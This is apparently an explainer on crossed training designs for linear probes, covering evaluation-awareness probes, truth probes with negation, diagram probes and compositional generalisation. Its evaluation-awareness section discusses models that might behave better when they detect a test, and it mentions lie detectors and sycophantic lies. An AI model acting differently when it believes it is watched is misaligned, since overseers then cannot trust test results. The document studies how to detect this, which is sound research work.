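An experimenter can keep a probe from learning a surface cue by building training data in which the cue carries no information about the label. In a crossed design, every value of the concept occurs with every value of the cue. An experimenter who suspects that a harm probe relies on grammatical form needs four groups of texts, or cells: harmful questions, harmful commands, harmless questions and harmless commands.

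The cue is uninformative as long as questions make up the same share of both classes, whether that share is 50% or 30%, so the cells don't have to be equal in size. But no cell can be empty, which is why reweighting did not help in Fomin's collection.

### What crossing does to the weights

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the concept moves one coordinate by 1 in either direction and the cue moves the other by 3. Once half of each class has the cue, the cue coordinate averages zero in both classes, so μ = (1, 0). Its variance within each class rises from 1 to 10 because the cue now varies there. The formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ then gives w ∝ (1, 0), so the probe gives the cue coordinate no weight and is right 84.1% of the time whether or not the cue is present. On the original data, this is lower than the 99.9% scored by the probe that used the cue.

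Crossing is less effective for a mass-mean probe if the concept and the cue move the activation in overlapping directions. Suppose the concept's direction a has length 1 and the cue's direction b has length 3, at 60 degrees to a. In crossed data, the mass-mean probe finds exactly w = a, but the cue still shifts the score by a·b = 1.5 up or down, more than the concept does. The probe correctly classifies only 31% of the positive texts that lack the cue, and 65% of all texts.

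The formula with Σ⁻¹ handles this better because it accounts for the variation that the cue causes within each class. It gives w ∝ a − 0.15b, so the cue shifts the score by only 0.15. Accuracy is 81% overall and 76% on the positive texts without the cue. Crossed data therefore work best with a method that uses the within-class variation, such as logistic regression.

### Evaluation prompts that look like benchmarks

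Several researchers have trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, because a model that can tell the difference might behave better during tests. Their training data usually pair benchmark questions with chat messages, so the format predicts the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, included both test and real-use prompts in each format. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

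The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Devbunova used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations, as a casual evaluation prompt. The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the deployment prompts in benchmark format by rewriting suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

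Length was another possible cue, since the benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew as many chat messages as benchmark prompts from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. The standard probe was trained on these two cells only, and a second probe was trained on all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

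| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's answers followed the format almost perfectly, and they hardly changed across the other reported layers between 8 and 31. A formal tone alone did not trigger the "evaluation" label. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in academic language without a benchmark template, the probe labelled about 0% of them "evaluation".

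Some of the first benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, which real benchmark prompts don't. The standard probe labelled 55% to 70% of these first rewrites "evaluation". Removing the answers raised the share to 94% or 95%, so the answers had made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

### Whether the second probe learned the concept

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. The test does not establish this, because its prompts are a random 20% of the same four sources. Every ShareGPT prompt is labelled "deployment", rewritten or not, and every prompt from another source is labelled "evaluation". Each label appears in both formats, but source still predicts the label perfectly, so a probe that recognised the sources would score just as well.

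The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. The MuTual prompts contain only the first line of a dialogue, which has little to suggest that anyone is testing the model, and Devbunova describes them as an approximation. They are also shorter than the others, because the length matching covered only the two cells used for the standard probe. In the fourth cell, DeepSeek's style may identify the rewritten prompts.

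That fourth cell may also have been small. The error rates reported for it across layers are 4.8%, 6.0% and 7.2%, which would match four, five and six errors in 83 prompts. If the cell had only 83 prompts, a measured error rate of 7.2% would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 15%.

Neither probe labelled any of the 520 AdvBench prompts or 400 HarmBench prompts "evaluation", although both collections exist to test models. Earlier probes by Nguyen and colleagues had consistently flagged safety benchmarks. Both probes classified nearly every prompt from their own sources correctly but missed all 920 of these, so they have probably learned something narrower than evaluation. Some misses would be reasonable, because a harmful request could also come from a real user.

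A stricter test is to train the probe on three cells and score it on the fourth, repeating this for each cell. Holding out the MuTual prompts would be especially informative because the probe would have to recognise evaluation prompts from an unfamiliar source in an unfamiliar format. Holding out the rewritten ShareGPT messages would be an easier test because the original messages, which cover the same subjects, stay in the training data. Devbunova did not report this kind of test.

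A failure on such a test would be harder to interpret than a success, because leaving out a cell makes the cue informative again. Suppose the held-out cell in the two-coordinate example has the cue but not the concept. Every remaining text with the cue is then positive. With both classes weighted equally, μ is (1, 1.5), the cue's within-class variance averages 5.5, and the formula gives w ∝ (1, 0.27). This probe classifies only 41% of the held-out texts correctly, while a probe using only the concept would classify 84.1% correctly.

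The experimenter can still do better using only the three cells. The positive texts occur both with and without the cue, so the difference between the two groups' average activations gives the cue's direction. Removing that direction from all activations before training restores 84.1% in this example. The method works only if the cue shifts the activations of positive and negative texts in the same way, and it also removes any part of the concept that lies along the cue's direction.

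### The follow-up on open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts to study a wider range of open models. They first asked the models whether a prompt came from an evaluation. On balanced crossed data, a judge relying only on format would have an AUC of about 0.5. The best of 32 runs reached 0.622, and some models that had done fairly well on ordinary chat transcripts fell to chance, such as Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which went from 0.676 to 0.508.

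Their probes are a better check on Devbunova's result because they trained the probes on other pairs of prompts and used the crossed data only for testing. Across ten Gemma models, the AUC at the best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, but they picked that layer using the same test data. The average AUC over all layers was only 0.459 to 0.601. The models may therefore contain some signal that transfers to new sources, but it is much weaker than one would expect from Devbunova's near-perfect scores.

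In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using another dataset, Nayan and colleagues report an AUC of at least 0.98 after rewriting and conclude that the model has a representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. But the rewrites shown in the paper's appendix put instructions before or after a prompt and leave the prompt itself unchanged, so any cue in its wording would survive. A probe based on class averages stayed near chance on the same material, which they take as evidence that the logistic probe did not benefit from repeated items. This comparison doesn't show which property the logistic probe used.

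Crossed data can also expose a misleading SAE feature. In an exploratory analysis of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, features 547 and 15800 both had higher average values on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. The values in the separate cells look quite different:

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 44.6 | 0.04 |
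| Deployment, casual format | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Deployment, casual format, formal tone | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Deployment, benchmark format, formal tone | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Feature 547 is active mainly on casual prompts, and feature 15800 is active only on the original benchmark items. Neither tracks the distinction between evaluation and deployment. This would not be visible from the class averages alone.

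### Truth crossed with negation and probability

Marks and Tegmark used a crossed design for truth by adding negated statements to their training data. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable, while "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although "France" is still the most probable country name in that position. The correlation between truth and the probability Llama-2-70B gives a statement is 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. In an equal mixture of the two, it would be about 0.03 if their probabilities had a similar spread. For the city statements, the correlations are 0.85 and −0.63, so an equal mixture would still leave a correlation of about 0.11.

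They also tested the probability explanation by training probes on 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probable statements are usually true, but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements are usually false. A probe that works on both kinds of dataset must therefore use more than probability.

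Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. For the city statements, most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish translations, so the probe may mainly have learned to handle the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements is more interesting because it extended to datasets with very different sentences.

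But a more accurate probe direction did not always influence the model's answers more. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false Spanish translations and measured how far the model's answer moved towards its answer for true statements, where 0 means no change and 1 a complete change. With mass-mean probes on Llama-2-13B, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to training data of "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction from the texts without factual claims scored 0.70, although it was a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark could not explain these results.

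*Truth is Universal* explains why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. It models the activation of a statement in dataset i as

μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation of that dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Because μᵢ includes whatever is constant within a dataset, neither direction can simply represent the topic or the word "not".

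A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If the polarity-dependent truth direction t_P is as long as the general truth direction t_G, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe scores the false ones higher. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

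The researchers estimated both directions by least squares, mainly in layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. They used statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with a negated copy of each statement. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. When they held out one topic at a time, t_G had an AUC near 1 on both kinds of statement, while t_P had an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. t_G also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. A detector built on these directions was 94% accurate at identifying lies that models told in more realistic situations.

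This topic hold-out is stronger evidence than Devbunova's random split, because the probe can't recognise the source. The researchers found the same two-dimensional structure in several Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, but it may not be as universal as the title claims. Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negated statements in Llama-2-7B, although those probes were trained only on affirmative ones. The crossed datasets also contain no sycophantic lies, on which Ying and colleagues' single-domain probes failed.

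### A "not applicable" class

A probe can answer correctly without identifying the object it is being tested on. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, encountered this when probing models that read diagrams. Each diagram had five labelled shapes, called nodes, in up to eight colours, and the probe had to predict the colour of node A from the activation for one small patch of the image. In pilot tests, it was 100% accurate on some patches because it reported the patch's colour without identifying node A. Similar shortcuts appeared for all 11 properties they tested, including shape and arrow direction.

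The researchers added an equal number of diagrams without the node or arrow in question and labelled them "not applicable". A simple calculation shows why this works, assuming that the five nodes have independent, equally likely colours. If a patch contains part of a red node, that node is A with probability 1/5. Otherwise, A is red with probability 1/8. The correct answer is therefore "red" with probability

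1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 0.30

Each of the other seven colours has a probability of only 0.10, so the best answer for a probe that detects only red is "red". Once half of the diagrams have no node A, "red" is correct with probability 0.15 and "not applicable" with probability 0.50. The probe's best answer is then "not applicable", which is wrong whenever node A is present. To name the colour, the probe must also detect that node A exists.

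Yoshida and colleagues report that this removed the shortcut. They also moved node A to the other side of the diagram and found that the most accurate patches moved with it. This result doesn't rule out a probe that only reads the local colour, because such a probe would also do best wherever node A is. Scoring the probe on diagrams without node A would test directly whether it had learned to check.

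The same idea could be useful for text. For example, a truth probe could have a third class made up of questions and commands that use the vocabulary of the factual statements but make no claim.

### Combinations missing from the training data

When the concept and the cue each have many values, an experimenter can rarely include every combination in the training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studied how many combinations an image classifier needs. The networks were trained to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. When each property had three values and the training data contained six of the nine combinations, accuracy was close to 100% on those six. On the other three, accuracy fell by about 78% for digits, but by only 3% to 17% for some other properties.

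In a harder version, each value of one property occurred with only one value of the other, so the two were perfectly confounded. Accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Using four times as many pictures barely helped, because more pictures of the same combinations could not separate the two properties. Adding new combinations did help, and most networks exceeded 90% accuracy on unseen ones after training on at least three-quarters of the possible combinations.

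Uselis and colleagues prove that far fewer combinations can be enough if the two properties contribute to the activation by simple addition. In that case,

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

so three combinations determine the fourth. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, two combinations per value, or 20 in total, are enough to build a linear classifier that gets the other 80 right, provided the contributions of the different values are otherwise independent. Pretrained image models met this ideal only partly. With two combinations per value, the best model exceeded 90% on some property in every dataset, but none was perfect. All the pretrained models did better with more combinations.

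The truth data do not fit this additive pattern, because the formula from *Truth is Universal* contains a term that depends on truth and negation together. Predicting the average activation of true negated statements from the other three cells gives an error of 4t_P. A truth probe could therefore fail on a missing cell even if the model represents truth well, so filling all four cells matters more for truth than for colour and shape.

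Training data should also vary a cue independently of the label rather than hold it constant, because a probe can still depend on a constant cue. In Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probes predicted the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes, with the same layouts available in two visual styles. For a pretrained image model, probes trained on one style had an average correlation between predicted and true positions of 0.91 in that style and 0.65 in the other. Style was constant in the training data and so could not predict position, but the probes still learned directions that partly depended on it. Training on both styles would have penalised this dependence.

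Even the correlation of 0.65 overstates how useful the transferred probes were, because correlation ignores errors of scale. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style, the probes explained 16% of the variation in position when transferred one way and 31% the other way. Probes on an untrained network explained only 1% and 2%, so pretraining had produced directions that were partly independent of style.

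### Cues that nobody has thought of

Each two-valued cue doubles the number of cells. Five cues and a two-valued label require 2⁶ = 64 cells, or 3,200 texts with 50 in each. Standard experimental designs can keep all six properties uncorrelated using only eight of these cells. But in a design this small, the combined effect of two properties can look like the effect of a third. Truth and negation have a strong combined effect, so this shortcut would be risky for truth probes.

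Filling the cells can also introduce new cues. DeepSeek-V3 wrote only one of Devbunova's four cells, so its style predicted "deployment" within the benchmark format. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompts in every cell would reduce this problem.

An experimenter can cross the label only with cues that someone has thought of. Devbunova considered length, format, tone and leaked answers, but source still predicted the label. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". To cross truth with common belief, they would need true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept, and the model would have to be able to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

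In the computer-drawn scenes, probes could predict the 12 position values accurately, but those values accounted for only 18% of the variation in one of the pretrained model's main representations. Some of the remaining variation may correlate with the label in any given dataset, giving probes further cues to use.
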